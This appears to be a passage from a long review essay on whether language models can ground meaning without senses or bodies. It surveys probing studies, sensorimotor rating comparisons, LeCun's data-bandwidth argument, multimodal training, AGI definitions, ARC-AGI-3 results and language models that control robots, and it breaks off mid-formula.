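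But fastText, a much simpler method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it, did almost as well, scoring 0.72. Basic statistics about neighbouring words scored between 0.70 and 0.72. Most of what the probes found was therefore available from the words that appear near colour words. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out, "red" may appear alongside "orange" more often than alongside "green". A stricter measure, which compared how similar each pair of colours was in the model and to the eye, gave a correlation of only 0.24 for BERT, another of the models, and 0.23 for fastText.

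Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model could use such structure. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), they showed a GPT model 60 examples of colour names paired with RGB codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue. The examples came from one part of the spectrum and the test questions from another. The right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. The marking was strict, so "wine" counted as wrong if the answer was "dark red". They also tested directions in a similar way, using small grids of text characters in which the position of one special character stood for a word such as "left" or "northeast".

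Unlike a probe score, these results show the model applying what it has learned to new cases. But it missed most of the colours, and because the codes and grids were both text, the experiment didn't require it to recognise a colour or a direction in the world.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from the Llama-2 models. They ran the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places through each model and fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and fitted probes for the years in which historical figures died. The largest model gave these results:

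| What the probe predicted | R² |
|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.911 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.864 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.359 |
| Year in which historical figures died | 0.835 |

Larger models did better, and more flexible probes did hardly any better than linear ones. New York was hardest because most places on its list were schools, churches and other buildings that few people write about.

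Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a high score could be misleading, because a model might store only which country a place is in, and the probe could learn where the countries are from the coordinates used to fit it. So they fitted the probe with one country left out at a time and tested it on that country. For each place, they measured the error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Random guessing would give an error of 50 percent. The error was 7 percent with all countries included and 16 percent for a missing country. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in exactly the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has something like a map. They also found single neurons whose activity varied with location or date, and report that basic interventions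 on these neurons support the idea that the model uses this information.

The names may also account for part of the score. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies, one of them on geography, against a baseline computed from the input text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others. The score of 0.911 therefore doesn't directly measure how much geography Llama-2 had learned beyond what can be inferred from the names.

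However, the map is weak evidence about how much the senses matter, because a reader without them has only a small disadvantage in geography. Nobody sees or feels latitude, and most people learn where Mongolia is from an atlas or a book.

### A board the model never saw

The most convincing case that a model can recover a hidden world from symbols comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves doesn't record these changes, so anyone reading it has to work out the colour of each disc from the moves.

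In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT model on lists of moves from 20 million games of Othello. Each move was one of 60 symbols, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The model's only task was to predict the next move, and it received no board, rules or information about which squares are next to each other. A program had generated the games by choosing legal moves at random, so the data contained no strategy to copy.

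After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. It had not simply memorised games. A version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe was wrong on at least 20 percent of squares, hardly better than on an untrained network. A probe with one more layer was wrong on only 1.7 percent, compared with 26.2 percent on the untrained network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a follow-up on the same model, found that a linear probe can read a closely related version of the board.

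Li and colleagues also tested whether the model used this information. Partway through the model's calculation, they adjusted the activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then let the calculation finish. If the model relied on its internal board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, its predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. Its predictions from before the change averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the altered board. The method worked just as well on another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, so the model could not have been recalling similar positions from training.

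This result weakens the octopus argument, because the network recovered the state of a board from a stream of arbitrary symbols and used that state. But Othello is an unusually easy case. The moves determine the board completely, the record contains no mistakes or omissions, and the board has only 64 squares. Ordinary text describes a far larger world and leaves most of it out.

### Where models and people disagree

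Symbols can convey board positions and maps well because both are patterns of relations. A smell or the effort of kicking a ball may be harder to learn from text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how four models and several thousand people rated about 4,442 words, including "flower" and "justice".

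The human ratings came from two existing collections and covered 18 features. Seven did not directly concern the senses or movement, such as how exciting something is or how easy it is to imagine. Six measured how much people experience something by sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body. The last five measured how much they experience it through actions of the hands and arms, feet and legs, mouth and throat, torso or the rest of the head. The models received the same instructions as the people, and each model rated all the words four times.

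Because people also disagree about such ratings, Xu and colleagues compared each model with individual people and asked whether it agreed with them less than they agreed with each other. The table shows the number of features for which they found no evidence that it did:

| Model | Training data | Non-sensory features (of 7) | Sensory features (of 6) | Motor features (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
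| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Across all four models, agreement reached the human level in 16 of 28 comparisons for non-sensory features, 4 of 24 for sensory features and 2 of 20 for motor features. The text-only models did not reach that level for any sensory or motor feature.

The models trained on text alone had still learned something about bodily experience. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), covered only the two GPT models. In it, GPT-3.5's ratings had a median correlation with people's ratings of 0.64 for non-sensory features and 0.35 for sensory and motor ones.

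GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features closely related to sight. How closely a feature was related to sight explained 70 percent of the variation in improvement between the two GPT models, and 26 percent between PaLM and Gemini. We would expect this if training on images helped. But the companies changed many other things between these models, and Gemini did not reach the human level on any sensory or motor feature despite being trained on images.

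Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the low agreement on movement. People may seldom write about how they move, or the knowledge may depend more on having a body. A larger or better-chosen collection of text could narrow the gap if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is. Their experiment can't show which explanation is right.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

A model whose ratings agree poorly with people's may have the relevant knowledge but be bad at turning it into a number on a scale. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini additional training on human ratings of how people experience words through the senses and movement. They then measured how well the similarities between words in the model's ratings matched those in people's ratings. On a separate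 set of English words, the correlation rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings, which covered the senses but not movement, raised it to 0.577 on the English words.

The English training set had 2,358 words. Ratings of so few words could hardly have taught the model what shouting or chewing is like, so the training probably helped it use what it had already learned from other data. However, the model's ratings improved very little when the researchers trained it with questions and answers instead. GPT-4o-mini can also process images, so the result does not show how much of its knowledge came from text.

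In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), researchers repeated two psychology experiments with 21 models, asking them to list properties of abstract concepts. People in such experiments often mention sensations, feelings and social situations. The models' answers differed greatly and consistently from people's in this respect. The researchers also found features inside Google's Gemma models that correspond to sensory, bodily and social aspects of concepts. These models apparently contain some of the information that people draw on, but do not use it in the same way when they choose what to mention.

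### What reading contributes to sight

Researchers can also test what a text-only model knows about the visible world by connecting it to a source of images and measuring how much its text training helps. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 language models on different amounts and kinds of text, then connected each one to a vision encoder, a separate network already trained to turn images into lists of numbers. In the main experiments, every model went through the same training with images and answered questions from the same 16 visual tests, so differences in their scores came from the text they were trained on.

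Researchers trained 16 models, each on a single kind of text, and tested them on counting, spatial relations and visual puzzles. The best models were those trained on code, mathematics or academic writing, and those trained on texts about subjects such as art and food, which often describe how things look. When the researchers mixed the kinds of text, results kept improving as they added text that involves reasoning, until it made up about three-quarters of the total. Some text about the visible world was essential, but adding more soon stopped helping. The best mixture had about 60 percent reasoning text and 15 percent visual description.

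The choice of mixture made only a modest difference, with average scores ranging from 30.7 to 32.7 percent across the mixtures tried. Training on text about mathematics and code helped a model reason about images, with three different vision encoders. Recognising what was in an image depended more on the encoder and on the training with images. When the researchers removed training examples aimed at perception, scores fell most on reading text and charts and on general questions about pictures.

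Han and colleagues also show that models can sometimes answer visual questions from the wording alone, so better reading may have improved the models' guesses as well as their use of the images. Still, the experiment suggests that a text-only model has skills it can apply to images once something else converts them into a form it can use, though reading does much less to prepare it for perception.

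### Borrowed senses

One objection is that none of this shows what a system could learn without senses, because people with senses wrote the text. They had already looked at sunsets, drawn maps and divided the world into objects worth naming. On this view, a language model has no grounding of its own and relies on that of the people who wrote its training text. *Language writ large* similarly holds that language models completely lack the sensorimotor grounding that connects people's words to things. It suggests that some of the models' apparent understanding comes from constraints already present in human language at a very large scale.

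The objection is correct about where the information comes from. Han and colleagues' results fit this, since their models needed at least some text about the visible world to do well. The experiments in this section therefore don't support the idea that intelligence could arise in a world where nothing has senses. They also don't test Chalmers's pure thinker, whose thoughts would not depend on anyone else's observations.

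The objection also helps explain where the models are weak. They can learn only from what people write, and people write about feelings and opinions far more than about what their torso does when they throw a ball. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025), a commentary on the study by Xu and colleagues, asks how deeply sensory experience is embedded in language and whether the two can be separated. If language already contains a lot of sensory information, "text-only" is a misleading description of what such a model has learned from.

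But the objection doesn't show that each intelligent system needs its own senses, because people also borrow knowledge from others. Blind people learn much about colour from those who can see, and nearly everyone's knowledge of atoms, ancient Rome and the surface of Mars comes from other people's observations. These examples show that borrowed knowledge can be real knowledge, but not that borrowing alone is enough, since people connect what they read to a body of their own.

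The objection also has little force against the Othello result. The people who invented the game and its notation had senses, but a program generated the 20 million games by choosing moves at random. The model recovered the board state that the program had to track, without drawing on anyone's experience of looking at a board. Text can carry information about whatever process produced it. When people write the text, that process includes their senses, but a model can learn from the text without having those senses itself.

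Whether borrowing matters for what a system can do is partly an empirical question. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if researchers can measure no difference between what grounded and ungrounded systems represent, there is little reason to say that grounding matters for the question being studied. By this standard, grounding matters little for the positions of Othello discs, but the ratings by Xu and colleagues suggest that it matters more for smell and movement.

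A text-only model also cannot check what it reads against the things described, a limitation these experiments did not measure. It can only compare texts with each other, which may be enough when most writers have described the matter correctly.

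## Language models given images, sound and video

One remedy for a model that can only compare texts with each other is to train it on images or sound as well. Chalmers notes that such multimodal models might escape the argument that language models cannot think because they lack senses. Some researchers also think that a system with more senses will be more generally intelligent. Their best-known argument compares how much data reaches a child with how much reaches a language model.

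### How many bytes a child has seen

The argument comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta. In an interview of March 2024, reproduced in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that a large language model trains on about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) at two bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he put the flow through the optic nerves at 20 million bytes per second. This gives:

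text: 10^13 × 2 = 2 × 10^13 bytes

child: 16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 = 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

The child's total is 58 times larger. Later that month, in *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) rounded the ratio to 50 and explained the 20 million bytes a second as two million nerve fibres carrying ten bytes each. Reading the text for eight hours a day would take a person 170,000 years, but a child sees as many bytes in 300 hours. LeCun concluded that most of what people know comes from observing and interacting with the world, not from language.

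LeCun's figures have changed since then. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, copies a written version of them. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes another version from his time at Meta, and The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a talk he gave in Paris after leaving the company.

| Version | Text (bytes) | Child's vision (bytes) | Child ÷ text |
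|---|---|---|---|
| Interview, March 2024 | 2 × 10^13 | 10^15 | 50 |
| Harvard slides, 28 March 2024 | 2 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 55 |
| Copy by Le, February 2025 | 10^13 | 10^15 | 100 (LeCun wrote 50) |
| Quoted by Economist Writing Every Day, undated | 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^14, at one megabyte per second for each eye | about 1 |
| Paris talk, 2026 | 10^14 | about 10^14 | about 1 |

LeCun has changed both sides of the comparison. He now says the text would take 400,000 years to read, which at the same reading speed is about 2.3 times as many words as before. He also counts nearly six bytes per word instead of fewer than three. His total for the child is about a tenth of what it was.

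The lower figure for the child agrees better with measurements. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes recordings from guinea pig retinas which, scaled up to the human eye, suggest about 10^7 bits per second. That is 2.5 million bytes per second for two eyes, or 1.4 × 10^14 bytes in four years. Each fibre would carry ten bits per second, an eighth of the ten bytes assumed in the Harvard slides. A forum post, *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, had also cited an estimate for the optic nerve about ten times lower than LeCun's. On LeCun's own later figures, a child has seen roughly as much data as a language model has read, rather than 50 times more.

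The result also depends on which machine we compare with the child. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) compared children with networks trained on up to several billion images, and calculated that children have not lived long enough to see that many. A comment on the forum post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* says that such comparisons should count the images that recent models train on and include blind and deafblind people. A child blind from birth receives none of the visual data that LeCun counted, yet learns to talk at nearly the usual age.

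### Redundancy and the ten bits that people act on

In the interview, Lex Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may contain far more knowledge than a byte of video. In Xie and Alanwar's example, the word "car" takes up a few bytes and a photograph of a car a few hundred thousand, but the word is enough for a listener to picture a box on four wheels. Video is even more redundant, because each frame is nearly the same as the one before.

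LeCun agrees that video is redundant and thinks this is an advantage. In self-supervised learning, a model learns by predicting one part of its data from another, so it needs redundant data, in which one part helps to predict the rest. A model can't learn anything from a string of random digits, because no digit helps to predict the others. In a video of a falling bottle, the earlier frames help to predict the later ones, and a model that learns to predict them well has learned something about gravity without anyone labelling the video.

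This is a good answer to the charge that video contains little worth learning, but it undermines the use of bytes to measure how much there is to learn. A film of a blank wall is even more redundant than a film of a street and takes up as much space uncompressed, but a learner has nothing more to learn from it after a second. How much a learner can gain from data depends on how many patterns it has not yet found in them. LeCun's own research also suggests this. He argues that a model can't predict every pixel, because nobody could predict the pattern of a carpet before the camera turns towards it. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead predicts a summary of the scene and leaves out the unpredictable detail, and so ignores many of the bytes he counted.

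He also made an argument to Fridman that does not depend on bandwidth. He said that intelligence has to be grounded in some reality, though a simulated one might be enough, and that people plan physical actions with mental models that have little to do with words.

People use very little of what they sense at any moment. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the human senses take in about 10^9 bits per second, while behaviour expresses only about 10 bits per second. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* attributes the first figure to the light receptors of one eye. Six million cones (the receptors for colour and detail) at 270 bits per second each give a total of 1.6 × 10^9. The optic nerve carries less than a hundredth of this, so most of the reduction happens before the signal leaves the eye.

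*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the second figure measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes per second. For a typist, it is the number of characters typed per second multiplied by the information in each. English letters are so predictable from their neighbours that each carries only about one bit, so typing ten characters a second comes to about ten bits per second. The exact path of the fingers doesn't count because it doesn't change the text. At this rate, a child's behaviour over 16,000 waking hours would fit into 72 megabytes.

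Xie and Alanwar cite two neuroscientists, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think the second figure is a limit on deliberate thought but not on the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the nervous system. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* likewise points out that much of the complexity of behaviour can lie in the body's structure, lower-level control and feedback from the senses, as it did in the passive walkers.

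Even if ten bits per second is right, a channel of that capacity might not be enough. A driver who sees a child step into the road only has to decide whether to brake, which is one bit. But the driver has to find that bit among everything else in view, and a moment later the important bit may be somewhere else. So the volume of sensory data is a poor measure of what a person gets from it, but the rest of the data may still be needed.

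### Why more senses do not mean more generality

The number of senses might be a better measure than the amount of data, but it depends partly on how one describes the system. All digital data are strings of bits, so a program can take pictures from a camera, samples from a microphone and readings from a thermometer, label each piece, and join them into one string from which another program could recover all three. The system then has one channel instead of three but receives the same information.

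According to Xie and Alanwar, most multimodal models convert images, sound and even robot actions into tokens and pass these to a language model. A model trained mainly on text can find patterns in other kinds of data. Xie and Alanwar report that one such model compressed pieces of photographs to 43.4 percent of their original size, compared with 58.5 percent for PNG, a standard image format. It compressed speech to 16.4 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for the audio format FLAC. A program compresses data well when it predicts them well, so the model had some skill at predicting pixels and sound. These percentages leave out the size of the model, which is needed to decompress the files, and skill at predicting pixels doesn't show that the model recognises what is in a picture.

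Recoding data can make a system learn more slowly, even when it makes no difference to what the system could learn in principle. If a program sends a photograph row by row, two pixels that touch vertically end up thousands of symbols apart, and the system has to learn that they are neighbours. An engineer can remove the need for this by building the layout of the picture into the network.

The number of senses a machine has also doesn't determine how many kinds of task it can do. A self-driving car may have cameras, radar, laser scanners, satellite positioning and wheel sensors, but all it does is drive. A text-only model can translate a letter, find a fault in a program, explain a tax rule and suggest a proof. The car is narrow because its makers trained it only to drive, so its training, not its sensors, determined how general it became. Similarly, Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind,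 gained a wide range of abilities through education.

Two weaker claims survive these objections. One is that some tasks need data that no other channel supplies. Suppose a machine has to sort cartons of milk into fresh and sour, and half of them are sour. If the cartons all look alike, a machine with only a camera will be right about half the time on average, however intelligent it is. Adding a sensor that detects sourness and delivers one bit per carton raises the best possible score from 50 to 100 percent. The camera already supplied millions of bits, so the gain doesn't come from bandwidth.

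Speech is a more common example, since a transcript leaves out the speaker's tone, accent and mood. Xie and Alanwar find that some models that accept sound lose the same information because their designers built them on speech-recognition software. When asked about a speaker's voice, these models base their answers on the words spoken.

The other surviving claim is that extra kinds of input may help a system learn faster. A child who hears "dog" while looking at a dog has a clue to the word's meaning that a reader lacks. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), a report on a competition to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters, notes that researchers have linked children's faster language learning to seeing the things people talk about. Experiments are needed to show whether machines benefit in the same way.

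### Having a channel and using it

A system can also have a sense and make little use of it. Xie and Alanwar tested this with a method that psychologists use on people. When two senses disagree, the ideal strategy is to trust each in proportion to its reliability. For a picture and a text about the same quantity, the weight of the picture should be:

w = (1/σ_p²) / (1/σ_p² + 1/σ_t²)

Here σ_p² is the error variance when using only the picture, and σ_t² is the error variance when using only the text. If the text has four times the error variance of the picture, the picture should get a weight of 0.8. If the picture is then blurred until the two are equally reliable, its weight should fall to 0.5. People combine sight and touch in roughly this way.

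Xie and Alanwar gave six vision-language models pictures and texts that contradicted each other, and varied how reliable each was. The models relied more on a source when it was more reliable, but this shift was only 11 to 82 percent as large as the ideal strategy requires, and many answers copied the text. Other studies they cite found that such models fail at simple visual questions and often answer without using the image. Training does little to make a model use images if it can already get the answer from the words. Adding a new kind of input therefore changes a system's abilities only if using that input improves its performance on the training data.

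### One network for many kinds of data

Google DeepMind trained a single network, called Gato, on 604 tasks. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed et al., 2022) describes how the team turned text, pieces of images, button presses and the movements of a robot arm into a single sequence of tokens and trained the network, which had about 1.2 billion weights, to predict the next token. Gato could caption photographs, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks.

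Gato showed that one network can handle very different kinds of data once someone has recoded them. It is weaker evidence that learning from one kind helped with another. The network learned to act mainly by imitating recordings of specialised programs, each doing a single task, so the range of tasks it could do reflected the range of recordings. A network that captions photographs and plays a video game may have learned two separate skills that share the same weights.

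Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, measured whether different kinds of data help or hinder each other. They trained models of 8 million to 30 billion weights on seven kinds, including text, images, speech and computer code, alone and in pairs. The results for a pair fitted a formula of this form:

L(i, j) = [L(i) + L(j)] / 2 − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

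L is the model's error when it predicts the next token, so lower is better. L(i) and L(j) are the errors of models each trained on one kind of data. N is the number of weights, D is the amount of data, and the other letters are constants fitted to each pair of data types. C represents how much the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms represent competition for the model's limited capacity, and they shrink as the model and its data grow.

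Suppose C is 0.1. If competition adds 0.3 in a small model, training on both kinds of data together raises the error by 0.2 compared with training on them separately. If competition adds only 0.04 in a large model, joint training lowers the error by 0.06. The researchers tested the prediction by training a model with 30 billion weights on speech and text together, and it did better than the models trained on one kind alone. This supports the claim that extra channels can speed learning, at least in large models and for data as closely related as speech and writing. But prediction error on speech and text doesn't measure how many tasks a system can do.

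### Whether pictures and text lead to the same place

If different kinds of data help each other, it may be because they describe the same world. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as neural networks improve, they come to represent data in the same way, whatever data they learned from. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's image of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarizes the hypothesis as the claim that pictures and texts are projections of one underlying reality, and that better models converge on its structure.

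Huh and colleagues found that better language models aligned more closely with vision models, though neither had been trained with the other. They measured alignment using photographs with captions. For each photograph, they listed the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly, and the ten captions that the language model represented as most similar to that photograph's caption. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to the listed photographs. Two matches gives a score of 0.2, and the alignment of the two models is the average score over all the photographs.

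If true, the hypothesis would weaken the case for giving models more senses. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) explains that if every kind of data leads to the same representation, one might as well use language, the most convenient source. But it argues that the agreement between models is partly an effect of small test sets. If a collection of photographs contains only two dogs, a vision model and a language model will both match them with each other, because nothing else is close. With thousands of dogs, the vision model might match a dog with one in the same pose, while the language model matches it with one that has a similar caption. The study also found that alignment stops rising with more recent language models, and that neither stronger models nor richer captions close the gap between text and vision.

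Other critics question the measure of similarity. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues themselves saw only a very weak trend with another common measure, even between models trained on the same kind of data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) summarises a mathematical argument by Gröger and colleagues that accidental correlations are more likely in larger models, so some of the growing agreement may be due to chance.

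*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) partly defends the hypothesis. It finds that the trend continues in newer models as long as the captions are clean and informative, but that a vision model and a language model are much less aligned with each other than two models trained on the same kind of data. The two studies differ on whether alignment is still rising, but both find that a large gap remains.

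In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that this gap is a property of the data, so larger models will not remove it. They show that no linear transformation (roughly, a rotation, stretching or shearing of one set of representations) makes existing vision and language representations match. They also find that vision-language models built from better-aligned parts make fewer of the mistakes typical of such models. This suggests that the misalignment matters in practice, although the finding is a correlation.

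A model's training method may matter as much as its size. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a small text model trained with LeCun's method, which predicts summaries instead of words. The model has 109 million weights and scored 0.184 for alignment with vision models, while a language model with 72 billion weights scored 0.154. Next-word prediction is apparently an inefficient way to learn from text what text and pictures have in common, so part of the gap that critics attribute to missing senses may come from the training method.

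On balance, this research suggests that the information in text and images overlaps, but neither can replace the other. This is unsurprising, since a caption such as "a dog on a beach" omits the dog's posture, the height of the waves and nearly everything else in the photograph. The overlap helps explain why text-only models capture so much about the visible world. An extra channel, such as images or sound, can add information that text lacks.

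### Whether images improve language or reasoning

Improvement on tasks unrelated to images, sound or video would be stronger evidence that training on them makes a language model more generally capable. Training on photographs should help a model describe photographs, but it would be more surprising if it helped with grammar or logic.

The best-controlled comparisons concern grammar, and they show no benefit from adding images. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), a study of small models trained on limited text, reviews earlier work and concludes that visual input has not reliably improved language performance. In some experiments, multimodal training lowered grammar test scores.

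The same study tested whether models given images fell behind because they needed more computation to use them. Some models applied the same layers repeatedly, which adds computation without adding weights or data. On BLiMP, a test in which a model must prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, models with repeated layers outscored a standard 48-layer model that used as much computation, by 5.4 percentage points with text only and 3.7 points with text and images. Extra computation therefore helped both groups but did not reliably narrow the gap between them.

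The gap may come from differences in the training text rather than from the images. For the multimodal models, captions replaced some of the other text. Captions are short and repetitive, and a model trained on fewer stories and conversations may learn less grammar whether or not it is also given images. These models were also tiny by current standards. If the pattern Aghajanyan and colleagues found holds here, we would expect different kinds of data to compete in models this small.

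Grammar is a narrow test, and these results don't show whether images improve reasoning. Han and colleagues studied the opposite effect, that of text on vision, by training models on different texts and then testing them on pictures. To run a comparable experiment on reasoning, researchers could train several large models on identical text. One model would also receive photographs with matching captions, and another the same photographs with the wrong captions, so that both processed the same amount of visual data. All the models would then be tested on mathematics, logic and planning problems that involve nothing visible. If the model with matching captions did better than the others, the images would have contributed something beyond extra data and computation.

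Comparisons between commercial models can't replace such an experiment. Multimodal models now score far higher on reasoning tests than the text-only models of a few years ago, but their developers have also changed the text, the size of the models and the training that rewards correct answers.

### Definitions that score the senses

Some definitions of general intelligence include the senses. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities worth 10 percent each, including visual processing, auditory processing, mathematics, reasoning and memory.

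Under this scheme, a text-only model can't score above 80 percent, however well it reasons. Adding sight and hearing could raise its score by 20 points without improving its other eight abilities. The scheme makes it easy to see where a system falls short, and many useful tasks do require looking and listening. But the weights are a choice, and Helen Keller would also have lost the points for sight and hearing. The ten abilities do not include touch or smell, on which she relied.

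In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a colleague (2026) argue that a definition based on human abilities does not define generality. They argue that humans are specialists in the tasks that mattered for survival, and seem general only because people cannot easily perceive what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human chess player, is good at chess compared with other people, but ordinary computer programs play far better. Many animals also do things that humans do badly, such as finding their way by echo.

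They propose a different goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system would have it if it could learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. It is measured by how quickly the system learns new skills. No sense has a fixed share of the score. A camera, an echo sounder or a price feed would count only if it helped the system learn a useful task.

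Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected to the claim that human intelligence is not general. He thinks this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that the brain could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

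Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that no system can be truly general. They rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats all others on average across every possible problem. Most of those problems have no pattern, but real-world problems share structure such as space, time and cause, and a system that learns this structure can use it on many of them. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together helps when the tasks have a common structure. They also leave open which tasks count as useful, so their definition involves a choice much like Hendrycks and colleagues' choice of weights.

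If general intelligence means reaching goals across a wide range of tasks, a sense matters only as far as the tasks require it. A system without hearing can't identify a bird by its song, for example, so it is somewhat less general. The size of the loss depends on how many tasks require hearing.

### How far systems without bodies have come

In *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a 2025 essay in the online magazine The Gradient, Benjamin Spiegel argues that adding senses to a language model is the wrong approach and will not produce general intelligence. Developers usually treat text, images and actions as separate kinds of data and join them afterwards. Spiegel thinks these divisions are artificial, since a person reads a street sign with the same eyes that see the street. He would instead start with an agent that interacts with its surroundings and let its ways of handling pictures and words develop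 from that interaction.

Spiegel also gives a reason not to generalise from the network that learned Othello. People can play Othello entirely with pen and paper, so its state is already symbolic, unlike that of a physical task such as sweeping a floor. He argues that a complete definition of general intelligence must include problems that arise in the physical world, such as untying a knot. In this argument, as in Tan and Jaiswal's, a body is necessary largely because of the tasks chosen. His case for learning through interaction, which Paolo and colleagues also make, does not depend on that choice.

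ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, requires a system to act but not to have a physical body. It consists of small games that the system has never seen and gets no instructions for, so it has to find out by trial and error what its actions do and what counts as winning. Each picture is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. That is two kilobytes of data, about a three-thousandth of an uncompressed high-definition video frame. People can solve all of the games.

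When the ARC-AGI-3 test came out, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that by September 2026, Astra had scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test, and the Standard one treats every company's models alike. Astra scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view as it works. The 62.7 percent score is the fairer one to compare with other companies' models.

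These results count against the idea that a system needs a physical body or high-bandwidth senses to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out its rules. They do not show how much training on images contributed, because the foundation did not compare Astra with a version trained on text alone. The games are also small, and every action has a clear result, unlike most actions in a kitchen. The foundation does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The 37-point gap between the two harnesses is still informative, because the model and the games were the same and only the software's handling of the record of earlier moves changed.

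## Language models that control robots

A robot, unlike a player of the ARC-AGI-3 games, has to turn each decision into motor commands many times a second, and its actions can still fail, for example if a cup slips from its grip. Engineers have been connecting language models to robots since 2022. Their results provide evidence on whether what a model learned from text helps it act, and whether training it to act improves its reasoning about other things.

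### From a camera image to a movement

In many robots, a language model picks the next step, such as "get a rag", and a separate program works out the motion. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes an early example, Google's SayCan (2022), which broke jobs such as cleaning up a spill into small steps. The language model's general knowledge, such as that a placemat makes a poor rag, helped with this.

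A vision-language-action model is a single network that takes in images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Its builders usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text from the web, then train it on recordings of robots at work, most of which come from people steering the robot by remote control. The model learns to reproduce the recorded movements from the camera images and the instruction. In use, it takes in the current images, outputs a short stretch of movement, and takes in new images once the robot has carried it out.

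A model controls a robot by outputting a list of numbers. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of robot models in homes, offices and factories, includes a pair of arms that needs 14 numbers at each moment: six joint angles and a gripper opening for each arm. A language model produces tokens, so these numbers have to be represented as tokens. *RT-2* (2023) divided the range of each movement into 256 numbered steps, so that a Google model could write its actions as text tokens. If the hand can move up to 10 centimetres left or right in one action, the range is 20 centimetres and each step covers about 0.8 millimetres. A command is then a short string of numbers, which the model learns to predict as it would predict words.

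This method cannot express anything finer than one step, and the model has to write the numbers one after another. Many later models generate a continuous path instead, often by a method called flow matching. During training, the program mixes a recorded movement, a, with random noise, ε:

x = t × a + (1 − t) × ε

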